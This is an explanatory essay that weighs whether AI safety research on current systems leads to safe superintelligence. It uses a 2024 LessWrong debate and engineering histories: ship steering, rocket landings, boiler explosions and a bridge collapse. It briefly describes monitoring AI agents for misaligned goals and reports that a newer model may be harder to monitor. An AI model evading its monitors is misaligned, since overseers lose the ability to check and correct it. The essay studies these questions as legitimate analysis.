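# Does safety research on today's AI lead to safe superintelligence? The argument from engineering history and its critics

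## The question and the exchange that posed it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most safety researchers work on existing systems, such as chatbots and AI agents that write code or carry out tasks on a computer. Many of them chose the field because they fear that superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could do irreversible damage. Nobody has built such a system yet, and even people who agree about the size of the danger disagree about whether research on today's AI leads towards a safe one.

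### The terms of the dispute

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check it. Most of the difficulty lies in the cases nobody can check. Singh (2026) points out in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that tests can reveal failures but cannot prove that no serious ones remain. This is usually tolerable with a chatbot, because the developer can fix the failures that testing missed. Some companies are nonetheless aiming at the harder case of superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, names a safe superintelligence as its only product.

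Interpretability, one of two research fields that recur in the argument, explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. The field exists because no programmer writes the rules a neural network follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and an engineer can learn almost nothing by reading those numbers directly. For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recently developed natural language autoencoders, which turn activations (the numbers a network computes while it handles a prompt) into readable text. A researcher can then compare that text with Claude's answer. The text might misdescribe the activations, so the method itself needs to be checked.

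Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people, or weaker AI, judge the work of a system more capable than they are. The most practical form at present is monitoring, in which a person or a second AI model reviews an AI agent's actions for signs that it was pursuing something other than its task. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports concerns that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. If a new model can weaken a monitoring method within one product generation, it is fair to ask how well the method would work after many.

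A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. A family planning a kitchen renovation may predict its length better by asking how long other people's renovations took than by adding up the items on the builder's schedule. The estimate depends heavily on which cases are in the set. Engineers could compare a suspension bridge made of an untried material with other suspension bridges or with other structures made of untried materials, and the two comparisons might give very different odds of collapse.

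### The exchange of May 2024

In May 2024 a user named catubc argued in a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, that AI safety research should stop. catubc reasoned that AI systems currently fail in obvious ways that people can manage, and that repairing those failures leaves the systems unsafe while pushing the remaining failures past the point where people can understand or anticipate them. catubc added that developers get the repairs for free and that these speed up capabilities research, the work of making AI systems able to do more. catubc also doubted that human minds could "fix" a superintelligence at all, least of all bit by bit.

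The proposal was to end safety research, or to move it inside companies under security guarantees. In the post, catubc thought either change would slow capabilities somewhat and leave developers to face the public over harms that were still manageable. The post's author also urged haste, expecting developers to train AI on massive sets of human biometric and neural data in about five to seven years. This would bring breakthroughs in long-term planning and social understanding, and probably a large increase in risk.

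Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that catubc had the usual course of technology backwards. He wrote that people generally "solve hard problems" by solving "related easy problems first", even when the technology becomes much more powerful. He asked readers to imagine trying to land rockets on barges before anyone had invented PID controllers and seen how they fail.

The example needs some unpacking. A PID controller is a standard device for holding a machine to a target, and lecture slides by Reyes Lúa (2020), in *Self-Learning Controllers in Contrast to Adaptive Controllers*, show the loop it sits in. The controller receives a measurement of the quantity that matters, such as a rocket's tilt, and adjusts a quantity that it can change, such as the angle of the engine. If e is the error, meaning the gap between the target and the measurement, the controller computes its adjustment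 u as

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

where P, I and D are constants that an engineer tunes. The P term responds to the present error, the I term to the error that has built up over time, and the D term to how quickly the error is changing. Each can cause trouble. With P too large, the rocket swings past vertical, corrects, and swings past again. The I term can go on accumulating while the engine is already at its limit, and then it drives the rocket far beyond the target. Engineers could learn all this on slower and cheaper machines than a descending booster.

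Kwa thought that much current safety research was related to the problem of superintelligence in the same way. He believed many researchers were studying easier versions of problems that would greatly advance alignment if solved. He gave the example of interpretability, whose most ambitious goal he considered a harder version of the less ambitious ones. He added that the research directions in a paper catubc had linked looked like ordinary AI safety research.

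Kwa's first version of the reply said that the burden of proof lay with catubc. After two readers objected to the phrase, Kwa added that he meant catubc's claim went against every reference class he could think of, so it needed an argument for why this case was different. The correction strengthened his position, because a claim about a reference class is evidence that anyone can test by collecting cases, while a burden of proof only settles who loses when nobody has evidence. It also cleared up a disagreement with another commenter, who wanted to put the burden on whoever claims to be able to make a very dangerous system safe. Kwa agreed that if OpenAI said certain techniques made a dangerous future model safe, OpenAI would have to show it. Whether a line of research is worth pursuing is a separate question, and past technology can provide evidence about it even when it provides none about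 whether a particular system is fit to release.

The same commenter then questioned the reference class, asking whether controlling a system that learns and evolves belongs with the problems engineers have generally managed to solve, such as steering rockets, and whether "powerful" means the same thing for a rocket as for a machine that learns autonomously. A more powerful rocket has more thrust, but it obeys the same equations of motion as a small one, and it learns nothing about the controller that steers it. PID controllers work well when engineers know how a machine responds and the response stays fixed. A system that keeps learning may satisfy neither condition.

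Learning alone does not put a system outside engineering, though. Control engineers also have self-learning controllers, the subject of Reyes Lúa's lecture. But the engineer who installs one still decides which quantity it should regulate and can measure whether it does so. In alignment, it is uncertain what the system has learned to pursue, and a stronger version of the commenter's objection would start from that uncertainty.

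The commenter also believed that control over such systems has a limit, however much research people do. *The Control Problem*, an essay sceptical of safe control, grants that flight once seemed impossible, as steering a rocket to the moon did later, and that controlling advanced AI could likewise turn out to be very hard but solvable. However, it rejects a researcher's assurance that alignment is possible in principle and asks for formal reasoning from empirically sound premises. This demand is strict, since few of the engineering successes Kwa had in mind began with a proof that they were possible. Its defenders can answer that few of those projects risked comparable harm if people were wrong about them.

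### Four kinds of progress

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, took a position between Kwa and catubc. He accepted that research tends to make progress towards its stated goals, and he did not want safety research to shut down. But he found it odd that nobody he knew of had a specific story of how tuning and interpreting language models would lead to safe superintelligence. Such work played only a minor part in his own story, although it made up most of the field.

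Kwa and Herd could both be right, because "progress" can mean several things. In the most demanding sense, it means finding a method that transfers, so that a technique from weaker systems still works on much stronger ones. The PID formula transfers in this way, since an engineer can use the same three terms for a factory valve and a rocket and retune the constants. Critics usually have this sense in mind. When catubc denied that anyone could fix a superintelligence bit by bit, catubc meant that the fixes would not carry over. When Herd asked for a story, Herd was largely asking which of today's techniques would still be in use at the end.

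Knowledge can transfer to a new system even when the method does not. An engineer who has watched one feedback loop oscillate knows to look for oscillation in the next, even if the new controller is completely different. Kwa's remark about observing how controllers fail points to this kind of progress, and defenders of current research rely on it more than on any particular technique. The claim that knowledge will transfer is safer than the claim that a method will, but it is also harder to disprove, since almost any experiment teaches somebody something. To be convincing, it should come with an explanation of which later decision the knowledge would change.

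Safety research also produces better tools and researchers. Software for inspecting networks, sets of test problems and people with several years' experience would remain useful even if every published finding turned out to be specific to the models of 2026. The supply of people is growing quickly. According to a review of the field's hiring in spring 2026, research fellowships in AI safety are expected to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates this year, but there is a shortage of senior researchers to guide them. Defenders almost automatically count these gains in tools and people as progress. Critics tend to reply that AI developers can hire the same people and use the same tools.

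The remaining possibility is that safety research might make present-day AI systems trustworthy enough to do later alignment research themselves, with people directing or checking them. This has no counterpart in rocketry, since a booster does not help design its successor. On this view, a method only has to work for the next generation of systems, which then help find its replacement. Defenders who expect AI to do much of the remaining research have this in mind, while their critics doubt that people could tell good alignment research from bad once an AI system was producing it.

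A critic can therefore be right that no current technique will work on a superintelligence, and a defender can also be right that the research makes progress. They disagree about which kind of progress would be enough.

### Does safety work speed up capabilities?

Safety progress of any kind can still do more harm than good. Herd wrote that safety research has to bring forward working alignment by more than it brings forward an AI capable of taking over. Research that brought alignment one year closer and dangerous AI two years closer would be a net loss, even though the progress was real. Kwa had allowed for this in his correction, writing that the speed-up might outweigh a significant safety benefit, but that anyone who believed this ought to say so clearly.

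The participants suggested several ways a speed-up could happen. The commenter who questioned the reference class argued that making models more usable helps companies keep building larger ones. Another worried that employees could leave a safety laboratory for a less careful company and take its results with them. This commenter wanted safety results kept under military-style secrecy, with long prison terms for anyone who leaked them. Someone on the other side pointed out that capabilities have come mainly from scale, and that safety research supplies neither better chips nor more efficient algorithms. That is a fair point about direct contributions, but safety research can also contribute indirectly, because a company that sells more reliable products has more money to spend on chips.

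Nobody in the exchange had measured any of this. Kwa thought the problem was mostly confined to work inside AI companies that aims at usability rather than safety. He suggested testing this by picking two 2024 write-ups at random from MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, and trying to argue that their effect on usability makes them harmful overall. His opponent conceded that people in such programmes can do much less harm than researchers who prepare OpenAI's models for release, but thought the main disagreement with Kwa was about how far anyone can control fully autonomous systems.

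Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted most of catubc's premises but rejected the conclusion. He tried to calculate an upper limit on how much safety research could speed up capabilities. More than ten times as many people seemed to be trying to advance capabilities as trying to improve safety, so if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities would advance less than 10% faster. If safety researchers instead stopped publishing, and this slowed their work by half, safety research would lose 50% of its pace to avoid a spillover that can hardly be as large as the effect of everyone switching.

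If dangerous AI were ten years away, a 10% speed-up would bring it about eleven months closer. Halving the pace of a ten-year alignment programme would make it take twenty years.

Greenblatt stated one simplifying assumption, that safety researchers are as able as capabilities researchers and have equally good ideas. The calculation also assumes that progress is proportional to the number of people, which leaves out computing power, and it relies on averages. A single technique from a small safety team could speed up the whole industry if every developer adopted it, and no one could predict that from headcount. The 50% loss also matters only if the work was making progress. Greenblatt thought that adding safety researchers indiscriminately could be worthwhile even if most of their research were worthless, though he acknowledged that steering the field might be better than enlarging it.

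Newer headcounts don't settle the ratio. An estimate from September 2025 put about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It covered organisations that do recognisable AI safety work, so it missed many academics. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson looked at the AI companies themselves and wrote, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, gives her count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

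That percentage compares safety staff with all other employees, including lawyers and sales teams. For Greenblatt's ten-to-one ratio to hold at these four companies, a little over a third of those other employees would have to work on capabilities, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the count. The count also depends heavily on how safety work is defined. The 2025 estimate put OpenAI's technical safety staff at 15, while Mentat cites about 200. Safety researchers are clearly a small minority, but the 10% in Greenblatt's argument is a rough guess.

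Safety work could also do harm without speeding anything up. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state catubc's worry about postponed failures more strictly. They assume that AI will eventually fail, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before failing. On those assumptions, a safety measure only makes the failure worse. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* made a similar claim for general readers, but it called for a halt to AI development, whereas catubc had called for a halt to safety research.

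The argument depends mainly on the assumption that failure is certain. Let q₀ be the probability of failure without a safety measure and H₀ the harm that would follow, and let q₁ and H₁ be the same quantities with the measure in place. The measure reduces expected harm when q₁ × H₁ is smaller than q₀ × H₀. If failure is certain either way, both probabilities equal 1 and only the sizes of the harms matter. If the measure cuts the probability from 50% to 10%, it reduces expected harm as long as H₁ is less than five times H₀. As a LessWrong reader noted, the argument does not apply to a pause in development, because a pause does not let systems grow more powerful before they fail. For measures short of a pause, much depends on how far research on weaker systems can lower the probability of failure in stronger ones, which Kwa tried to estimate from the history of engineering.

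## The case that hard problems are solved by way of easier ones

Kwa's reply to catubc is only a few lines long, and it leaves some of its steps unstated. With those steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. Engineers usually solve hard problems by first solving easier, related ones, even when the technology becomes much more powerful along the way.
2. The problems that AI safety researchers study today are easier relatives of the problem of making a superintelligence safe.
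3. Nobody has shown a special reason to treat superintelligence as an exception.
4. Current AI safety research is therefore probably progress towards a safe superintelligence.

### What would defeat the argument

This is a statistical syllogism, which infers something about one case from what is true of most cases of its kind. A doctor reasons this way when she expects a broken wrist to heal in about six weeks because most do. The conclusion is only probable, and a fact about the individual case can overturn it even if the general rule is true. If the patient has a bone disease, for example, the doctor should stop relying on the usual figure.

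The claim about how engineers usually work is about frequency, so enough counterexamples would defeat it. Kwa gave one example and no count. Counting is also hard, because histories of technology mostly describe problems that somebody solved. To test whether stepping stones (easier problems whose solutions make a harder, related problem easier to solve) help, researchers have to include the failures or trace what the easier problem contributed in a particular case. Suppose that engineers solved 40 out of 100 hard problems, and that they started with an easier relative in 36 of those 40. If they also started with an easier relative in 54 of the 60 problems they failed to solve, the share would be 90% in both groups, and the easier work would have made no difference to the odds of success.

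The choice of cases also matters. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, observes that people see the failures of established engineering as blemishes on a long record of improvement, whereas failure seems to be the rule for software projects. AI systems are software, so a critic could fairly question using rockets to estimate their odds of success. But Kwa's claim is about how people eventually solve hard problems, and a field can solve its problems step by step even if many of its projects fail. Software's poor record would count against his claim only if the lessons of easier projects regularly failed to help with harder ones.

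Defenders of the claim that today's safety problems are related to the superintelligence problem must show that the two share more than a name. Understanding a small network and understanding a superintelligence might be one problem at two sizes, as Kwa assumed when he cited Evan Hubinger's levels of interpretability, or they might be two different problems. The online essay *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* makes this objection about oversight. Its author had expected AI systems weaker than humans to be able to oversee one another without catastrophe, and so does not consider their success much evidence about superhuman systems. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a result supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If oversight of weak systems would succeed either way, a defender needs an experiment whose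 outcome depends on whether oversight of strong ones is possible.

A critic can also accept both of these claims but point to a relevant difference between superintelligence and past technologies. A difference is relevant only if it removes something that made easier problems useful in the past. To judge that, we need to know what those problems provided.

### What an easier problem supplies

The mathematician George Pólya gave the best-known general advice on solving hard problems by way of easier ones in *How to Solve It* (1945), a guide for students and teachers. He told students who were stuck to look for an auxiliary problem, one they would work on only because it might help them solve another.

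To find the diagonal of a box with sides a, b and c, a student can first solve an easier problem, finding the diagonal of its rectangular base. By Pythagoras's theorem, this is √(a² + b²). The base diagonal and the height c are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the diagonal of the box, so applying the theorem again gives √(a² + b² + c²). The student has used both the result of the easier problem and its method. Pólya wanted students to check for each kind of help separately: "Could you use its result? Could you use its method?" He also warned that working on an auxiliary problem takes time from the original one, and that this time may be wasted.

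In mathematics, Pythagoras's theorem holds for a box of any size, while an engineer who makes a machine ten times larger has to check whether the old solution still works. But an easier engineering problem can also supply more than a result and a method. Engineers who build an automatic steering device for a small boat may produce a part that other machines can use, and they will certainly learn some of the ways such devices fail. They may have to invent instruments to measure the boat's motion. If they also work out a theory of why the device failed on one boat and worked on another, they can predict how it would behave on a third. The engineers can also bring their skills, both written and unwritten, to a harder problem.

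### From ship steering to rocket control

The first formal analysis of the PID formula, the basis of Kwa's rocket example, was about steering ships. *Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) recounts that navies became interested in automatic steering partly because their guns were firing over longer distances, and a ship that swung from side to side spoiled the aim. Several inventors had built devices that turned the rudder in proportion to the ship's deviation from its course. These worked reasonably well on small vessels but badly on large ones. In 1922, Nicolas Minorsky, a Russian engineer who had emigrated to the United States, explained why.

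For small deviations, he described the ship's motion by an equation that amounts to

A·α″ + B·α′ + k·ρ = W

where α is the angle by which the ship is off course, α′ is how fast that angle is changing, and α″ is how fast the rate itself is changing. A is the ship's inertia, B is the resistance of the water to turning, ρ is the rudder angle, k is the strength of the rudder, and W is a disturbing force such as wind. If the rudder responds only to the deviation, then ρ = P·α and the equation becomes

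A·α″ + B·α′ + kP·α = W

Only the resistance B now damps the ship's swings, which die away at the rate B/2A. Minorsky noted that the inertia A grows faster than the resistance as ships get larger. If one ship has four times the inertia of another but only twice the resistance, its swings take twice as long to die away. A method that worked well enough on small ships had failed on large ones, and the theory identified the quantity responsible.

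A worked case shows how bad the swings can be. Take A = 1, kP = 1 and B = 0.2 in suitable units, and release the ship from rest at 10 degrees off course. The part of the deviation that reappears on the other side is

exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)), where ζ = B/(2√(A·kP))

With ζ at 0.1, the ship overshoots to 7.3 degrees on the other side, then swings back to 5.3, and so on. If the rudder also responds to the rate of turn, with ρ = P·α + D·α′ and kD = 1, the damping rises from 0.2 to 1.2, ζ becomes 0.6, and the overshoot shrinks to 0.9 degrees. A good helmsman does much the same by easing the rudder before the ship reaches its course.

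A steady wind causes a different problem, because the rudder must stay at an angle to resist it. A controller that responds only to the deviation and its rate can hold that angle only while the ship is off course, so an error of W/(kP) remains for as long as the wind blows. The integral term removes this error by turning the rudder further until the deviation is zero, but too large an integral term makes the ship unstable. Minorsky's condition for stability, in the same notation, is (B + kD)·P > A·I.

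He also examined delays. If the deviation signal arrives late by time T, the damping falls from B + kD to roughly B + kD − kP·T. In the worked case, a delay of half a unit would raise the overshoot from 0.9 degrees to about 3.1.

In 1923, Minorsky tested an automatic steering controller on the battleship *New Mexico*. It responded to the ship's deviation from its course and to how fast that deviation was changing. At first the ship kept swinging about two degrees each way because the rate signal was too weak. After he added a response to angular acceleration, the rudder moved no more than two or three degrees. The test depended on earlier instruments, including the gyrocompass and a device Minorsky had invented to measure the rate of turn. The US Navy then removed the equipment because crews strongly opposed automatic steering.

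This history is messier than Kwa's one sentence suggests. According to Bennett, people built controllers with integral and derivative action throughout the nineteenth century, and Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, traces some forerunners of modern controllers back to windmills. The system that shipowners bought came from Elmer Sperry's company and was designed largely by intuition. One of the company's directors called part of the mechanism "an unscientific dodge", and Minorsky did not show until 1937 that it worked by responding to acceleration. *Origins of the Servo Motor* describes similar work at General Electric, where engineers developed electronic controls for naval guns in the 1920s with little theory.

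The reusable product came later still. *Development of the PID Controller* (Bennett, 1993) reports that two instrument companies began selling controllers with all three terms for industrial processes in 1939. Most of the people who built and studied such controllers in the 1930s did not know of Minorsky's paper. Practice, theory and product therefore did not develop in a neat sequence, although each eventually became useful to engineers working on other machines. The list of known failures also kept growing. Lecture slides from Lund University describe rudder movements that are too quick to affect a ship's course but still add drag and wear out the steering gear. Engineers prevent them by filtering the rate-of-turn signal, and they must choose the filter carefully.

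Åström's *Ships and Aerospace* lists rockets among the reasons for German work on flight control after the Treaty of Versailles banned the country's air force in 1919. The V-2 missile of the Second World War carried an electronic device, designed by Helmut Hoelzer, that combined the rocket's deviation with its rate of change. The same mathematics covers ships and rockets, with different numbers, but the rate matters even more for a rocket. Thin air barely resists turning, so B is close to zero, and a rocket controlled by its deviation alone would swing indefinitely from 10 degrees on one side to 10 degrees on the other.

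### Landing on a barge

To land itself, a rocket that can hold its direction also needs guidance, which means choosing a path to the ground that it can follow with the fuel and thrust it has. Spacecraft had landed on the Moon under engine power in the 1960s, but the Moon has no wind. On Earth, McDonnell Douglas began flying the DC-X in 1993, an experimental rocket about 12 metres tall that rose, hovered, moved sideways and came down on its engines. The company and later NASA flew it twelve times, until a landing leg failed to extend in July 1996 and the rocket fell over and burned. SpaceX's Grasshopper made eight flights in Texas in 2012 and 2013, the highest to 744 metres.

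These vehicles tested the last part of a landing at low speed, and both could hover. The first stage of SpaceX's Falcon 9 cannot hover when it returns, because it is nearly empty and a single engine at its lowest setting produces more thrust than the stage weighs. If the engine fires too early, the stage stops in mid-air and starts to climb, and if it fires too late, the stage crashes into the deck. Suppose a stage falls at 200 metres per second and its engine slows it by 20 metres per second every second. It needs 1,000 metres to stop. If the engine starts a tenth of a second late, only 980 metres are left, and the stage reaches the deck at about 28 metres per second unless extra thrust makes up the difference.

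PID control could not solve this problem by itself, because its three terms correct errors in following a path but do not choose the path. A better approach is to have a computer search for the path that uses the least fuel, but this is difficult because a running engine has a minimum thrust. Full thrust to the left and full thrust to the right are both allowed, but their average is zero sideways thrust, which may be too little for the engine to produce. Mathematicians call a problem convex when the average of any two allowed choices is also allowed. Computers can find the best solution to a convex problem quickly and reliably. On other problems they may get stuck on a poor solution, which would be dangerous with ten seconds left before impact.

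Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found a way around this in 2007, while working on landings on Mars. They added a variable that made the problem larger but convex, and proved that, under the conditions they assumed, the best solution to the new problem always satisfies the original limits on thrust. Engineers then tried the method on a small test rocket in California. Lars Blackmore had helped develop the method at the laboratory before joining SpaceX. He wrote in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* (2016) that SpaceX used onboard software for fast convex optimisation.

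The first attempts to land at sea still failed. In January 2015 a Falcon 9 booster ran out of the hydraulic fluid that moved its steering fins and hit the landing barge at an angle. SpaceX loaded more fluid for later flights. In April a sticking valve delayed the engine's response to commands, and the booster came down with too much sideways speed and tipped over. Minorsky had analysed this kind of problem, a delay inside a control loop, for ships 93 years earlier. SpaceX landed a booster on solid ground in December 2015. It lost two more at sea early in 2016, one of them because a leg did not lock, and landed one on a barge for the first time on 8 April 2016.

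Kwa's example mostly holds up. Landing a booster surely required feedback control and knowledge of how it fails, although SpaceX has published too little about its software for outsiders to say how much of the original formula is still in it. The new guidance method also came from easier problems, since engineers could develop it through work on Mars landers and small test rockets before anyone relied on it to land a booster.

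But people studied ship steering because better steering was useful in itself, not in order to land rockets, so they did not have to guess which part of the problem would matter to engineers in 2016. AI safety researchers who justify today's work by its value for superintelligence do have to make such a guess. When their work also makes present systems safer, their position is more like Minorsky's, and the guess matters less.

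### Exploding boilers

PID control is about making a machine perform. The history of steam boilers is closer to safety researchers' concerns, because boilers were useful but kept killing people.

James Watt's steam engines ran at low pressure, between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt opposed it because he feared explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines. In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who specialises in safety, compared what followed with the spread of computers. She argued that software was repeating several of the mistakes that had made boilers dangerous. IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the paper in 2021.

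American steamboats were the first to use high-pressure engines widely. The first deadly boiler explosion on one happened in June 1816, when the *Washington* exploded in Ohio during its trial run. The US Commissioner of Patents later counted 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 that killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths over the same years at about 3,270.

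Engineers tried to make boilers safer by fitting valves to release steam at a dangerous pressure and plugs of soft metal that would melt if the boiler became too hot, but explosions continued to increase. Leveson gives two reasons. Engineers knew a good deal about the engine but not about what happened inside the boiler, so they were guarding against causes they did not understand. They had also assumed that careful, trained people would run the machines, but many operators had little training and could get more work done by overriding the safety devices. A rudimentary understanding of steam had been enough to build safe low-pressure engines, but the closely related high-pressure engines needed a deeper science, so success with the easier engines was not enough to make the harder ones safe.

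The Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia that promoted applied science, set out to learn why steam boilers exploded. In February 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps 60 people. The Secretary of the Treasury then agreed to pay for experiments that the institute estimated would cost about $1,500. This was the first time the federal government had paid for private research. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the work. One group built a glass boiler 14 inches long so that they could watch the water inside, and an iron one three feet long for larger tests. They also blew up boilers in an abandoned quarry. A second group, under the chemist Walter Johnson, built machines to measure how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

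The experiments disproved several popular theories. In the tests, adding water lowered the pressure, although many engineers believed that cold water turned instantly into explosive steam when it touched overheated metal. A slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler, not only a sudden one as steamboat crews thought. Steam pressure could also squeeze some ingredients out of the soft-metal plugs, which made the plugs unreliable. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, suggested enclosing the metal in a tube so it would respond to the heat alone. The institute reported on explosions in 1836 and on materials in 1837.

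In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke told what happened next as a story of science and public pressure overcoming resistance to regulation. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. One account gives 151 deaths, while another lists 117 survivors out of more than 300 people on board, which would mean over 180 deaths. Congress passed a law that year requiring inspections, but it did not specify what inspectors should look for, and their only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service and required inspectors to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. It also let them license engineers and required a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering.

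Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested Burke's story against estimates of how far people travelled by steamboat on the western rivers. Traffic grew so quickly that a rising number of explosions could hide a falling risk. The following averages come from their yearly figures:

| Period | Explosions per million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 0.044 |
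| 1848–1852 | 0.008 |
| 1853–1860 | 0.002 |

The rate had therefore fallen by about four-fifths before the law of 1852, and it fell by nearly three-quarters afterwards. In their statistical model, the law of 1838 had no measurable effect, while the law of 1852 had a clear one. Much of the early improvement probably came from boilermakers and mechanics solving small problems one after another. For example, the pumps that fed water to the boilers used to stop whenever the boat did, so water could run low at the dock while the fire kept burning. By the early 1850s, many boats had a separate pump that ran all the time.

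Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. Their model cannot settle this because it does not measure the effect of research separately. The findings also took a long time to reach the people who needed them. The institute's journal carried the report on explosions, but only 500 other copies were printed. Few people on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from it.

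One of the most direct products of the research also did badly. Cadwallader Evans's safety guard used the institute's work on soft metals to warn engineers of an overheated boiler. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) quotes a steamboat captain so confident in the guard that he offered to stand over a set of boilers and defy anyone to blow them up. The Treasury had the guard on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. It apparently did not work well, engineers resented it, and it had disappeared by the early 1860s. The knowledge of what caused explosions lasted much longer. Steamboats are very different from AI systems, but the example supports the view that a field can make progress even when its current techniques are later abandoned.

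### From knowledge to a safety code

The law of 1852 did not cover factory boilers. In July 1867 a boiler exploded at a cotton mill in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and killed six people, including an 11-year-old boy on his first day at work. Winpenny's *Mill Hands and Boilers* describes how a coroner's jury heard witnesses for almost two weeks without finding the cause. A professor suggested that hydrogen had caught fire inside the boiler, though the Franklin Institute had shown three decades earlier that water in a boiler does not break down into hydrogen and oxygen.

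Robert Thurston, an engineering professor, continued the experiments by taking boilers to remote places and blowing them up. In 1871 he reported that a boiler could burst at a lower pressure than it had withstood in a test. Passing a single test therefore didn't guarantee that a boiler was safe, which was a good reason to inspect boilers regularly. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company had a financial reason to do this because it had to pay when an insured boiler exploded. Its inspectors recorded defects and condemned some boilers, and from 1870 the company published the results. Even so, it recorded 365 explosions in the United States in 1897.

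In 1905, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain, where high standards were already compulsory, and 383 in the United States. One of the American explosions, at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and led the state to adopt rules for boilers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then drew up a common code for boiler design and construction. Its first edition is dated 1914, ninety-eight years after the *Washington* exploded.

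Much of that delay had little to do with science. In 1817, a panel in Philadelphia recommended testing boilers and fitting a second, locked safety valve, even though it did not know why boilers exploded. The state legislature ignored the recommendations, and Congress required both measures 35 years later. The difference between Britain and the United States in 1905 is also hard to explain by knowledge, since engineers in both countries could read the same research. In this respect, the case supports Kwa's argument less than it may seem to. Research on easier problems can make a technology safer only if people apply the findings, and statements about how engineers solve hard problems tend to omit this condition.

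Leveson advised engineers who were putting computers in charge of dangerous machinery to keep systems simple and to add complexity only as fast as experience allowed. The control software for one Canadian nuclear shutdown system had about 6,000 lines of code, few enough for engineers to check thoroughly. A British system then under review had 100,000, too many for the best checking methods of the time. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had instead replaced the usual mechanical safeguards with software, and between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses. Leveson also thought that software researchers spent too much effort on inventing tools and too little on finding out whether and why they worked. The same concern applies to AI safety research, because researchers who don't know why a fix works have little basis for predicting whether it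 will work on the next system.

### Conditions the two cases share

In both histories, people could see the failures. Cameras recorded boosters falling over on barges, and boiler explosions were obvious. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that reports of new ones arrived almost daily. Investigators could not always see the cause of a failure, as the jury in Lancaster discovered, but they at least knew there was something to explain.

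Society also survived these failures and could learn from them. This was true even of the worst, which destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* near Memphis in April 1865 and killed more than 1,000 people. SpaceX risked even less when it tried to land its boosters. Each booster had already finished its paid work, so in a crash the company lost only a rocket stage that it would otherwise have thrown away. Leveson warned that computers might be different, because even a few accidents could be disastrous when software controlled a dangerous enough system.

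The physics stayed the same from the easier problem to the harder one. Steam followed the same laws in a 14-inch glass vessel as in a 32-foot boiler, and Minorsky's equation applied to ships of every size. This allowed engineers to work out why an old method had stopped working and change the method. It did not make a larger or more powerful machine safe, as the move to high pressure showed.

Tests also resembled real use, though less closely than the other conditions might suggest. Unlike Grasshopper, the Falcon 9 booster could not hover, and boilers that had passed a pressure test could later burst below the test pressure. Engineers learned from real use what the tests had missed, and they could try again because the failures were survivable. A field where such failures would not be survivable needs tests much closer to real use than rocket or boiler engineers had.

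## Engineering cases that break the pattern

Engineers usually design suspension bridges the way Kwa described, building shorter spans before they attempt longer ones. By the late 1930s, this had worked well for decades. But in November 1940, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the third-longest suspension bridge in the world, broke up in a 42-mile-per-hour wind four months after it opened.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

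A suspension bridge hangs its roadway, or deck, from cables running over two towers. In the nineteenth century John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied collapsed suspension bridges and concluded that wind was their greatest enemy. The engineer Henry Petroski wrote in American Scientist (2004) that Roebling added diagonal cables to stop any motion the wind might start. Later designers considered these cables redundant and left them out. Through the 1930s they also made decks shallower and narrower, partly because many new bridges stood in remote places where two lanes were enough. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck only 39 feet wide.

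Its designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of the wind. They had not allowed for what happens when a deck starts to twist and so changes the flow of air around it. On a deck with solid sides like Tacoma's, the changed flow can push in the direction of the twist and feed it. A simplified equation for this has the same form as Minorsky's equation for a ship:

J·θ″ + (c − a·U)·θ′ + k·θ = 0

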